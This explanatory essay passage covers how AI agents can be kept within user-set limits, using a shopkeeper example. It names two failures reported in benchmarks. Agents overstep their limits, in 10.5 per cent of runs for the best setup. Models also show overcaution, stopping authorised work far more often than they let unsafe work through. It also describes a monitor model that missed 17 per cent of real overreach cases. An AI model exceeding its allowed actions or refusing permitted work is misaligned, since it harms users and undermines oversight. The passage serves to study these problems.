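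Both documents leave room for limits that users set. Anthropic's document tells Claude to examine a request to loosen its behaviour more closely than a request to be more careful, which resembles the rule suggested earlier that adding a limit should be easier than dropping one. However, both rank the business that deploys the model above the user in most matters. If the shopkeeper's assistant came from her bank, the bank could tell it to discuss only the bank's own loans. Anthropic says such a business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Neither document guarantees that a model will treat a user's "never" as absolute.

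These are statements of intent, and the benchmarks suggest that systems fall short of them in practice. In the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the best combination of model and software, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, still overstepped its limits in 10.5 per cent of runs.

### Too many requests for approval

An agent that asks before every step gives the user full control as long as she reads the requests. Anthropic has reported that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of them. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But someone who has approved nearly every request has little reason to expect the next one to be different and may read it less carefully, a problem often called approval fatigue. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, even two questions about preferences made people check the AI's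 answers less.

One remedy is to ask only about certain actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user about every "always" action, such as uploading a file, and about no "never" action, such as scrolling down a page. A separate language model decides whether to ask about each "maybe" action, such as clicking a button. These are the hardest to judge, because the shopkeeper could open a lease and sign it with the same kind of click.

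Anthropic tried something similar by having a second model decide which of Claude Code's actions to stop. In Anthropic's own tests, the second model blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. That may be better than a user who approves everything without looking, but it would be a poor safeguard when a house is at stake.

Models can also be too cautious. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) instruct models to ask a human about an action that commits the user to something only when it is also risky, for instance because it is destructive, costly or hard to reverse. According to Pochampally, the models in that benchmark stopped authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

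Whether an agent acts on a user's approval also depends on how it worded the request. After an agent had asked a question, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent went ahead in 97.5 per cent of cases when it had simply asked for permission, but in only a third when it had asked about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or on Monday?" A request for approval should therefore describe one action and its consequence, as in "Sign the lease? You could not leave for five years."

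An assistant should not ask users to approve an action that breaks one of their hard constraints. If the shopkeeper has ruled out pledging her house, asking her "Pledge the house? Yes/No" lets her undo that prohibition with a careless click.

### Limits outside the model

A block outside the model works even when the model forgets an instruction or fails to act on it. If the shopkeeper's bank lets the assistant read her account but not make payments, the assistant can't spend her money, even if it misunderstands her or her message is lost. Replit's separate databases work the same way.

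Such blocks can also reduce how often a system asks for permission. Anthropic reported that, in internal use, Claude Code asked 84 per cent less often when it ran in a closed environment with access only to chosen folders and websites. The environment blocked many harmful actions, so users no longer had to approve every safe step.

Fixed permissions are crude, however, and researchers are trying to fit permissions to each task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that works out which operations a user's request implies and has online services block any others until the user agrees. If the shopkeeper asked her assistant to pay the electrician's bill, it could pay the electrician that amount but would need her approval to pay anyone else. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) covers rules about the order of actions, such as getting the user's explicit confirmation before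 going further.

An outside block also has weaknesses. Someone still has to translate the user's sentence into a rule that software can apply, so the errors found in U-Define can recur. A rigid block also applies even when it does harm. The £500 spending cap described earlier would stop the £700 insurance premium even if the assistant understood the danger. Many limits are also hard to express as permissions. For example, no bank can detect that a payment for longer opening hours breaks a promise to the shopkeeper's brother.

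A block can do even less when the assistant only gives advice, because the shopkeeper signs the papers herself. A separate program can still check each draft recommendation against her list of limits before she reads it. If the assistant can act for her, she needs both blocks and instructions. Blocks suit the few acts that would be disastrous and are easy to define, such as signing a charge on the house, and instructions have to cover the rest.

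### What a guarantee covers

Some researchers offer mathematical guarantees. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a person working through a series of problems, such as diagnosing one patient after another. For each problem, the person names a set of possible answers, the AI replies with its own set, and the two keep exchanging sets until the person stops. The correct answer then becomes known.

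The user defines two kinds of error and sets the highest acceptable rate for each. Counterfactual harm occurs when the AI leaves out the correct answer even though the person already had it, which might lead them to abandon it. The user decides what "already had it" means, for example that the answer was in the person's latest set or in two sets in a row. A complementarity error occurs when the person has missed the correct answer and the AI fails to supply it.

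After each problem, the system compares what happened with those rates. If it has just made an error, it includes more answers in its future sets, and if not, it includes slightly fewer. Let *E*ₜ be 1 if problem *t* involved counterfactual harm and 0 if it did not, let ε be the acceptable rate, and let η be the size of the adjustments. After *T* problems, the theorem guarantees that

(1/*T*) × Σₜ *E*ₜ ≤ ε + (1 + η)/(η*T*)

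The same bound holds for the other error, with its own rate. If ε is 5 per cent and η is 0.1, the guaranteed maximum error rate is 16 per cent after 100 problems and about 6 per cent after 1,000.

The guarantee needs no assumptions about how people behave or which problems arise. It requires that the correct answer becomes known each time and that the possible answers form a definite list. It also requires that if one of the user's rules turns out, after the conversation, to have applied to a round, the system could have treated it as applying during that round. The theorem doesn't limit how many answers the AI can list, so the system could keep its error rate low by listing so many that the list is of little use.

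In an experiment, 50 people each estimated the number of shapes in 20 pictures, after seeing each picture for a second. The error rates settled near their targets. With one version of the system, people whose first guess included the right number dropped it in 5.1 per cent of cases when the AI's set included it and in 35.3 per cent when the set left it out.

The shopkeeper could use a system like this to forecast daily customer numbers, because she learns the answer every evening and can tolerate some mistakes. It would not protect her house, because she decides on the loan only once and nobody will ever tell her the correct answer. An average over many decisions can also stay within its target even if one mistake loses her the house.
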